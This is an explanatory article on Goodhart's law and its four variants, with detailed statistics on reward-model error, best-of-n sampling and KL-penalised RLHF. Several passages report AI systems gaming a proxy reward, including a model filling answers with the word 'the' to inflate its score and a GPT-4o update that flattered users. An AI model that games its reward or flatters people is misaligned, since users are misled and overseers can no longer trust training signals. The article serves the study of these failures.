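# The four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial

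## Goodhart's law and its division into four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and writers on education, medicine, management and machine learning have since used it. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed that the law covers four separate mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He and David Manheim turned the proposal into a short paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018).

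### From monetary policy to a general rule

Goodhart came to the law through a failed forecast of his own, which he recounts in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped estimate how much money the British public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked stable for both narrow money (M1) and £M3, a broader aggregate that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure of monetary conditions. It also cited the apparent stability as a reason to lift direct controls on bank lending, which ended in 1971.

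Broad money then grew far faster than the estimates implied, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of rules. Banks could now compete for deposits, and some offered such high interest that a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. The relation for M1 remained stable. Similarly, in other developed countries during those years, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

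Goodhart introduced his law as an aside at a conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He never claimed that it had much theory behind it, and in a later article, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. It leaves out the statistics and the central bank, so it applies to an exam or a hospital waiting list as easily as to a money supply.

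The American psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile formulated a similar law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one case he described, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently.

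### One name, several mechanisms

These sayings describe a measure diverging from its goal but give little explanation of why it happens. Campbell's law mentions corruption, but a measure can fail even when nobody corrupts it. An employer who hires the applicant with the best test score will tend to hire someone who was lucky on the day, even if every applicant was honest. Garrabrant complained that people used one name for failures that arise in different ways and call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the loose terminology had kept people from understanding any of the failures well.

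The list of variants took a few months to settle. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forerunner from 2017, starts from a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimizing a proxy selects for cases where the proxy overstates the goal. It lists three mechanisms, none of them causal. The later version lists "(at least) four", which leaves room for more.

In all four variants, the goal, V, is what the designer wants, and the proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that the designer optimizes. When both are on the same scale, the error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X.

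Manheim and Garrabrant place these in a small formal model (they write G for the goal and M for the metric, here V and U). A system can be in any of a set S of possible states. The goal gives each state s a number V(s), and the proxy gives it another number U(s). The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, does not know enough to act on V(s) and has to act on U(s). The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states that reach it:

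A = { s in S : U(s) ≥ c }

A college that admits students by exam score fits this setup. The applicants are the states, their ability to do the course is V, the score is U, and the pass mark is c. Optimizing harder means raising the pass mark. Under the paper's definition, a Goodhart effect happens when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. The sharp cut-off is used for convenience, and selection can also work by making high-scoring states more probable, as in evolution, where each generation descends from the survivors of the one before.

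### Selection and intervention

The threshold model describes selection, which means choosing among existing options by their proxy value without changing the options or how they arise. The college uses its pass mark to decide which applicants to admit, and setting the mark doesn't teach them anything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, which works to some degree because height and ability are correlated to some degree.

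Intervention means acting on the world to change a variable. Their example is a person who carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, so someone who searched a year of street photographs for days with many umbrellas would find mostly wet days. But opening an umbrella on a dry day does not change the weather, because rain is what causes people to use umbrellas. The correlation is therefore useful only to the person searching the photographs.

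Regressional and extremal failures require only selection. Causal failures require an intervention, so Garrabrant suggests identifying them by whether they go away when the designer samples cases with a high proxy value instead of trying to produce them. Adversarial failures require a second agent with its own goal, which the threshold model does not include.

### The four variants in basketball

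MIRI's *New paper*, the 2018 announcement of the taxonomy, illustrates each variant with height and basketball.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error, so the goal falls short of what one would expect from the proxy. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the player Garrabrant considered the best at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well.

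In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. His height was due to a pituitary disorder.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and starts practicing basketball. Height is the goal here and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. Practice improves the person's skill but does not make them taller.

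Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goal exploits the designer's use of the proxy. For example, aspiring professional athletes who know that teams want tall players might lie about their height.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, people who quote Goodhart's remark mostly have the adversarial variant in mind. The British banks of 1972 fit it only loosely, because they were chasing market share and had no particular interest in the Bank of England's statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant concede more generally that the four categories do not match the original discussions of the older laws, because nobody had stated those laws formally.

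Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimization gets stronger, the failures appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They don't prove the order, but they use it to warn that a designer who has dealt with the failures visible under weak optimization may still meet the rest.

### Reward models as proxies

Much of the experimental work on Goodhart's law uses language models, because researchers can increase the optimization gradually and observe the result. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers collect preferences and use them as a proxy signal because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

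Labelers see a prompt and two answers to it, and mark the answer they prefer. A developer gathers many such pairs and trains a reward model on them. This is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, as *Notes on RLHF*, a reader's summary of Lambert's book, describes it. For a prompt x and an answer y, call that number U(x, y). Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which WalkingLabs' *Reward Models* sets out. The probability that a labeler prefers answer a to answer b depends on the gap between their scores:

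P(a preferred to b) = σ( U(x, a) − U(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. For each pair in which the labeler preferred a, the training loss is −log σ( U(x, a) − U(x, b) ). The loss is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 higher than the other answer, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 lower. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the loss, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

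Error can enter in two places, because the labelers' choices stand in for what the designer wants and the network stands in for the labelers' choices. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert therefore calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

The developer then optimizes a policy against the reward model. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y for each prompt x.

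Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, so this is pure selection, and n takes the place of the threshold c. With n = 100, the chosen answer's proxy score is on average at about the 99th percentile of the policy's answers to that prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. With nothing to hold it back, the policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains. The quantity to maximize is

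E[ U(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E denotes the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's. For a given prompt it is the average, over answers from the trained policy, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy gives more weight to answers that the starting policy rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

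What the penalty does is easiest to see at the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. There the new probability of each answer is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^( U(x, y) / β )

If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by β, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Halving β raises this ratio to about 7.4. An answer that the starting policy could never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its score.

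KL divergence also puts the two methods on a common scale. If ties and repeated answers are rare enough to ignore, best-of-n sampling moves the output distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000, so taking a hundred times as many samples only slightly more than doubles the divergence. Reinforcement learning can move the distribution much further.

Checking whether V rises with U requires measuring V, and asking people at every step of training costs too much. In a set-up that Lambert describes, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this cost in 2023 by treating the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, as the true goal. The gold model labeled comparisons, smaller reward models were trained on those labels, and the policy was trained against a small model only. The small model's score, the proxy, kept rising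 during training, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell.

Overoptimization means raising the proxy past the point where the goal stops improving or gets worse. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

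It also happens in products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it agree with almost anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's post-mortem, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards in training. The offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers had reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked flattery.

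## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for noise in the proxy

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest of the four variants. A high score is partly error, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests. How much worse depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between the options.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that the goal V and the error X are independent and normally distributed (they follow the bell curve) with mean zero. The designer sees only the proxy, U = V + X. For an option with proxy value u, the expected goal is

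E[ V | U = u ] = u · Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, the result follows from symmetry: V and X enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of u.

In the general case, let k be the fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), and consider V − kU, the part of the goal that the formula doesn't predict. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU has mean zero whatever the value of U. When U = u, the expected goal is therefore ku. Any error makes k less than 1, so the formula shrinks the estimate towards the average.

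With 1,000 options and both variances equal to 1, the proxy has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best proxy score is about 4.58. On average, half of that score comes from V and half from noise, so the chosen option has a V of about 2.29. A designer who could measure V directly would get 3.24 on average, and one who picked at random would get 0. The noisy proxy is therefore well worth using, although the winning score is about twice the V the designer gets.

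The same calculation for other numbers of options gives these averages:

| Number of options | Highest proxy value | Goal of the chosen option | Goal with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selecting harder widens the gap between the proxy score and the true value of the goal from 1.09 to 2.72. But the true value also keeps rising, and stays at about 71 percent of what it would be with a perfect proxy.

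Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a somewhat more general version, which allows the means to differ from zero:

E[ V | U = u ] = E[V] + ( u − E[V] − E[X] ) · Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) ) + ε

The result assumes that V and the error X are independent and continuous and that V is normal. If X is also normal, ε is zero and the formula is exact. The result also covers an error with a distribution of any shape that stays within a small distance δ of its mean. In that case ε is not zero, but it becomes negligible compared with Var(X) as δ shrinks. An above-average score tends to overstate an option's true value because true values slightly below the score are more common than those slightly above it.

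The term E[X] shows that a constant bias does not affect which option is chosen. A proxy that overrates every option by 10 points still ranks them in the same order.

Under these assumptions, the expected goal rises linearly, or very nearly so, with u. Gao and colleagues conclude that regressional Goodhart alone cannot make the goal fall as the proxy rises. The gold reward eventually fell in their experiment, so either the error did not satisfy the assumptions or another variant contributed.

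### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Statisticians have long called this effect regression to the mean. Students who get the top scores in one exam usually do a little worse in the next, even if they have forgotten nothing, because some of them were lucky the first time. If ability and luck have equal variances, a student who scored 20 points above average can expect to score 10 points above average next time.

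Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, that project will on average be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose that three projects are all worth zero and that each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such projects, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the paper.

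An estimate is unbiased if repeated estimates of the same project would average out to its true value. Unbiased estimates can still be wrong on average for the projects a decision-maker selects. The decision-maker doesn't know the true values and has to choose by the estimates, and among projects with high estimates, more have been overrated than underrated.

Disappointment is not the same as a bad decision. In the example with three worthless projects, the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 but loses nothing, since the other two were no better. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows how the two come apart as the true values of the three projects move away from each other. When neighboring projects differ by one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations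 the figures are 92 percent and 0.21. (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in the simulation.)

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He says the optimizer may well be deciding correctly, and the mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value. He also accepts a reader's comparison with the winner's curse in auctions. If several builders bid for a contract and each misjudges the cost a little, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and may lose money on the job.

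### When the highest score is the wrong choice

Garrabrant advises a designer who faces only this variant to choose the option with the highest proxy value anyway. Its score will be too high, but it is still the best bet. The shrinkage formula supports this advice when the noise X has the same variance for every option, because it then multiplies every score by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

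The advice can fail when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that V has mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two options:

- Option A scores 3, with an error variance of 3. Its expected goal is 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75.
- Option B scores 2, with an error variance of 0.25. Its expected goal is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

B is worth more than twice as much as A despite its lower score. A would need a score above 6.4 to be the better choice.

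The problem gets worse with many options, because the noisy ones take most of the top places in the ranking. Suppose there are 500 options as noisy as A and 500 as precise as B, all drawn from the same distribution of true values. The best score averages about 6.1 among the noisy options and 3.4 among the precise ones, so the highest score overall almost always belongs to a noisy option. That option is worth about 1.5 on average, while the top-scoring precise option is worth about 2.7. The designer would do better to discard all the noisy options without looking at their scores.

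A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a small example of this using boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. Nine others had labels that could be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest read 60. All nine held 45 coins.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulated the problem for a policy choosing among three answers, the worst of which had by far the noisiest score. They drew 1,000 sets of scores and each time let the policy shift probability towards the higher-scoring answers. In 39 percent of cases, the policy did worse than choosing at random. When the policy took the noise of each score into account, this happened in 0.15 percent of cases.

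So the designer should pick the option with the highest expected goal value, which is the option with the highest score only if the noise is equal across options. Even then, the highest score is sure to be the best choice only for some error distributions, because with some non-normal errors a very high score is mostly a sign of a very large error.

### Where the noise in a reward model comes from

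A reward model's scores contain noise from the people who label the answers, the limited number of labels, and the randomness of training.

People who judge the same pair of answers twice do not always make the same choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had first called it "slightly better". Random choice would give at most 50 percent. If each person had a stable preference and every judgment had the same independent chance of matching it, a repeat rate of 68 percent would mean that one judgment in five was wrong. The sample is small, but differences in taste between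 people cannot explain the result, because the study compared each participant only with themselves.

Different people also disagree with each other. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80 percent agreement between human annotators on 300 pairs, compared with 60 to 75 percent in the earlier work it cites. Language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time. This higher agreement means less noise but not necessarily less error, because models that share a mistake also agree.

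The share of unreliable labels seems to vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, 39.0 percent in HH-RLHF and 47.8 percent in SHP, three public collections of human preferences. These figures count labels that a procedure flagged as suspect, and a flagged label may reflect an unusual taste rather than a mistake. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. This makes the noise unequal, the condition under which picking the highest score can go wrong. Some researchers now try to measure these differences in noise directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models that output both a score and a standard deviation for each answer, trained on pairs that several people had labeled.

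Training averages over many comparisons, which reduces the effect of labeling mistakes on the scores. If every label had the same chance (below one half) of being flipped, a reward model with unlimited data could recover the right order, although the gaps between scores would be too small. With limited data, some of the mistakes still affect the scores. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, even though their labels contained no human noise.

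A more recent benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four. Its developers trained 120 reward models and found that using only part of either of their two datasets made the models worse. Among the models trained from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best one trained on the first dataset scored 75.4 percent on factual accuracy and 76.2 percent on spotting off-topic answers. The best one trained on the second scored 62.5 and 92.3 percent. The two datasets differ in kind, so not all of this difference is noise, but a developer who has only one of them cannot tell which of the model's judgments would have changed with the other.

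Randomness in training adds error even when the data stay the same. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten identically configured reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs and compared their scores for the same answers. The variance across the ten ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's predicted chance of being preferred from 50 to 88 percent. The models also disagreed about the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so their scores differed by more than a harmless constant offset. To save computing time, the researchers trained the ten models as separate output layers on one shared, frozen network, so the experiment leaves out any variation that would come from training the whole network ten times.

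This last kind of error is random only before the reward model is trained. The finished model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answer again does not average the error out. Best-of-n sampling will keep selecting the answers that this particular model happens to overrate, and reinforcement learning can gradually train a policy to produce them. Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce the part of the error that differs between them.

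### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

Some critics of the taxonomy object that regressional Goodhart is ordinary imperfect measurement and should not count as a form of Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote of a regularity that collapses under pressure, and Strathern of a measure that ceases to be good. In the example with equal variances, nothing collapses, because an extra point of proxy predicts half a point of goal both near the average and for the best of 10,000 options. The proxy was imperfect from the start, and selection did not make it worse. Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect supports the critics' objection, since it requires the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

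Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless treat this variant as the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure avoids it. Any such measure diverges from the goal in the tail, and the table above shows the gap growing as selection gets stricter. A designer who expected 4.58 got only 2.29, even though the measure was right on average before anyone used it to choose. Critics fairly reply that, on average, half of a high score is error whether or not anyone selects on it, so the designer's mistake was to read the raw score as a forecast.

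Selection weakens the correlation between proxy and goal among the options that survive it. When the goal and the noise have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent by proxy value. If a college admits only the highest scorers on an exam, their scores will be a poor guide to which of them are most able. In that sense, the measure has become worse through use. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range, and it would appear in any narrow band of scores, including one in the middle. The slope of the regression line stays the same, so a still higher pass mark would still admit better students on average.

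The objection is weaker when the noise is unequal. Suppose that V has variance 1, that half the options have an error variance of 0.25 and the other half an error variance of 15, and that the designer cannot tell which are which. Among options with a proxy value of 2, the average goal value is about 0.79. It falls to 0.44 at a proxy value of 3 and 0.28 at 4, because nearly all scores that high come from the noisy half. At still higher scores it slowly rises again, staying at about a sixteenth of the proxy value. The relationship that held at ordinary scores therefore breaks down under stronger selection, even though every error is normal, unbiased and independent of the goal. Gao and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because a mixture of two normal errors with different variances is not itself normal.

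The objection therefore holds for equal, normal noise, where "regressional Goodhart" is a new name for regression to the mean. It does not hold for all noise, because measurement error alone can make the expected value of the goal fall as the proxy rises.

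## How the tails of the error decide whether selection helps

Noise whose distribution differs between options can make the goal fall as the proxy rises. Noise with the same distribution for every option can do this too, if very large errors are common enough. The tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, matters most.

### Rare, large errors

Suppose that V has a standard normal distribution, and that the error X is 100 for a random one in 1,000 options and 0 for the rest. The designer draws n options and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, U = V + X. The averages are as follows:

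| n | Chance that at least one option has an error of 100 | U of the chosen option | V of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.8 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.6 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 95.9 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 101.5 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 102.5 | 2.50 |

A small pool usually contains no large error, so the option with the highest V gets the highest score. But an option with an error of 100 outscores every option without one, whatever its V is. If the pool contains exactly one such option, the designer picks it and gets a V of 0 on average. With n = 1,000, the chance that the pool contains exactly one is 37 percent.

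The recovery occurs because the designer can choose among many options with large errors. With n = 10,000, about ten options have an error of 100. Their errors are equal, so their scores rank them correctly by V. The designer gets the best of about ten, so drawing 10,000 options achieves about as much as drawing 10.

The recovery depends on the error having a maximum. If one option in 100,000 had an error of 1,000, V would fall a second time once the pool was large enough to contain such an option. If errors have no upper limit and their probability falls slowly as they get larger, larger pools will keep producing larger errors, and V may not recover.

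Tests with small pools give little warning. With n = 10, V averages 1.52, compared with 1.54 for a perfect proxy. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a goal with a limited range. If two proxies differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times that range. A defect in the top thousandth of scores therefore has little effect on the results until n approaches 1,000.

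### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x is eventually larger than e^(−tx) as x grows. Power laws, the log-normal distribution and Student's t distribution are heavy-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and so is any distribution with a maximum, including that of the error in the example above.

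To see why this matters, suppose that an option scores u and that its error is independent of V. Either V is high or the error is. If V equals v, the error must be u − v. Seeing the score therefore makes V = v more plausible relative to V = 0 by a factor of f(u − v) / f(u), where f is the probability density of the error. For v = 1, the factor is:

| Error distribution | u = 5 | u = 10 | u = 100 |
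|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 90 | 13,000 | about 10^43 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, density proportional to x^(−4) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

With normal error, higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of a high V, because an error of 100 is far less likely than one of 99. With exponential error, the strength of that evidence does not change with the score. With power-law error, an extreme score provides almost no information about V, because an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99.

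Gui and colleagues prove this for best-of-n sampling with a bounded goal and independent error. As n grows, the average V of the chosen option rises towards its maximum if the error is normal. If the error is exponential or Laplace (a two-sided exponential), the average levels off below the maximum. If the error follows a power law or is otherwise heavy-tailed, the average returns to that of a random option. For example, if V is uniform between 0 and 1, exponential error with mean 1 limits the average to 0.58, and with mean 0.1 to 0.90.

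They also simulated pools of up to 512 options. When the error had a Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, V always peaked and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is still heavy-tailed but looks almost normal. In that case V was still rising at 512 options, and the fall that the theorem predicts would appear only in larger pools. A stronger correlation between proxy and goal delayed the fall and made it smaller but did not prevent it.

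### Correlation among the top scorers

A designer who selects strictly cares whether U still tracks V among the highest scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between U and V within the top fraction α of options, ranked by U, as α shrinks. It assumes that the error X is independent of the goal V, so the correlation across all options is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of X divided by that of V.

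If V and X are both normal, the correlation falls to zero, but very slowly, and V keeps rising throughout. With equal variances, the correlation is still about 0.18 in the top millionth.

If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at a finite threshold. Once the threshold is above 1, no option can pass it without some error. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amount by which an option clears the threshold then no longer depends on its V, and stricter selection leaves the average V unchanged. For small ε, the paper puts this final average at about 1 − 3.46ε, but it appears to treat the variance of V as 1. The variance of a uniform V is 1/12, which gives 1 − 0.29ε. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the average V would level off at about 0.86 once the designer keeps only the top 14 percent of options.

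With power-law error, the correlation can become negative. Take errors with a density proportional to x^(−4), for which the average error above any level is 1.5 times that level. Suppose the designer keeps options with U of at least 11. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11 to pass, so those that pass have an average U of 16.5. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 10, so those that pass have an average U of 1 + 15 = 16. Among the options that pass, those with lower V therefore have higher scores on average. As the threshold rises further, the average V falls back to that of a random option.

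When both V and X follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If V has the heavier tail, a very high score usually reflects a very high V, and the correlation approaches 1. If X has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, although this may take extremely strict selection. In one example, it happens only at around the top one in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a top fraction smaller than ε may be counterproductive. The limit would be about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995.

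The rule is a rough warning about heavy-tailed error, and it is too strict as general advice. With independent normal error, stricter selection always raises V. Even when the goal is uniform and the error has a density proportional to x^(−4), the best cut-off at a correlation of 0.9 is near the top 12 percent, by direct calculation. A college whose exam correlates 0.9 with ability therefore has no reason to admit half its applicants, unless it suspects that a few scores are wildly wrong.

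### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback can fail completely if the error X is heavy-tailed. For any target average of the proxy U and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true value V is light-tailed under the starting policy, its average stays close to where it started. The proof does not require V and X to be independent.

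The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting one but gives an extremely high-scoring answer slightly more often. Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability t^(−3), for t above 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise acts as before, raises the average U by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.02.

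The designer of such a policy can lower the divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If the policy exceeds a score of a million once in 100,000 answers, the average U again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. This does not work with light tails. If the starting scores exceed t with probability e^(−t), each of the two changes raises U by about 10 and produces a divergence of about 10.

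The last step of the proof relies on V having light tails. A small KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly, so the policy's average V must stay near its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" because optimization has achieved nothing for the designer, even though V does not have to fall below where it started.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. The authors think it more likely that ordinary training with a KL penalty would increase both the reward and the divergence, and then V might rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once U is very large, a policy can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good, so it may give up quality to stay within the divergence target. Bounding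 the reward prevents unlimited gains of this kind, but clipping it can also discard information the designer wants.

In one demonstration, a language model with one billion parameters was trained on a proxy that combined a reward model's score, which stood in for the true value V, with an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted during training to target a fixed divergence. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers were full of the word, and the proxy passed a billion. This shows that the failure can occur in training, but the error was designed to cause it.

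The result for light tails is much more favorable. If X is independent of V and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. This is because the optimal policy reweights each answer by e^(U/β), which splits into two factors:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Since V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of X but leaves that of V alone. V ends up with exactly the distribution it would have had if the developer had optimized V directly with the same β. The error wastes some of the divergence but does not reduce V. If V and X are both standard normal and β is 0.5, each has an average of 2 under the new policy.

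The theorem is worded to cover every light-tailed error, but this argument needs tails thinner than any exponential. If X is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(X/β) becomes infinite when β falls to 1, and no optimal policy exists for β below 1. A companion theorem about keeping only options with U above a threshold uses the stricter condition. Under that condition, the average V of the kept options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V returns to its starting value.

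They checked the threshold results by simulating best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 options. The error had half the standard deviation of V, except in one case where its variance was infinite. With normal error, the V of the selected option kept rising as n grew. With Student's t or log-normal error, it usually rose at first, then began to fall around n = 100 or 1,000. With the infinite-variance error, it never rose much above zero. Independent noise can therefore make selection useless, which makes it harder to separate regressional from extremal Goodhart.

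*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of the problem. If the tails of the scores are no heavier than about e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the highest of n scores grows only about as fast as (log n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n sampling can't make U arbitrarily high with almost no divergence. But this bound limits only the proxy. If θ is less than 1, the error can still be heavy-tailed enough for V to return to its starting average.

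### When the error depends on the goal

Reward models' errors probably depend on quality, and when they do, light tails alone no longer protect V. Kwa and colleagues show this with an example in which V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and X is zero otherwise, so the proxy is unbiased at every value of V.

A score above 10 could come from an option with V above 10, which has a probability of about 10^(−23). It could also come from a mediocre option with an error of about 9 or more, which has a probability of about one in two million. Nearly all very high scores therefore belong to mediocre options, and V cannot grow without limit. (The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. It should be 1, because the normal noise still favors the best of the mediocre options.)

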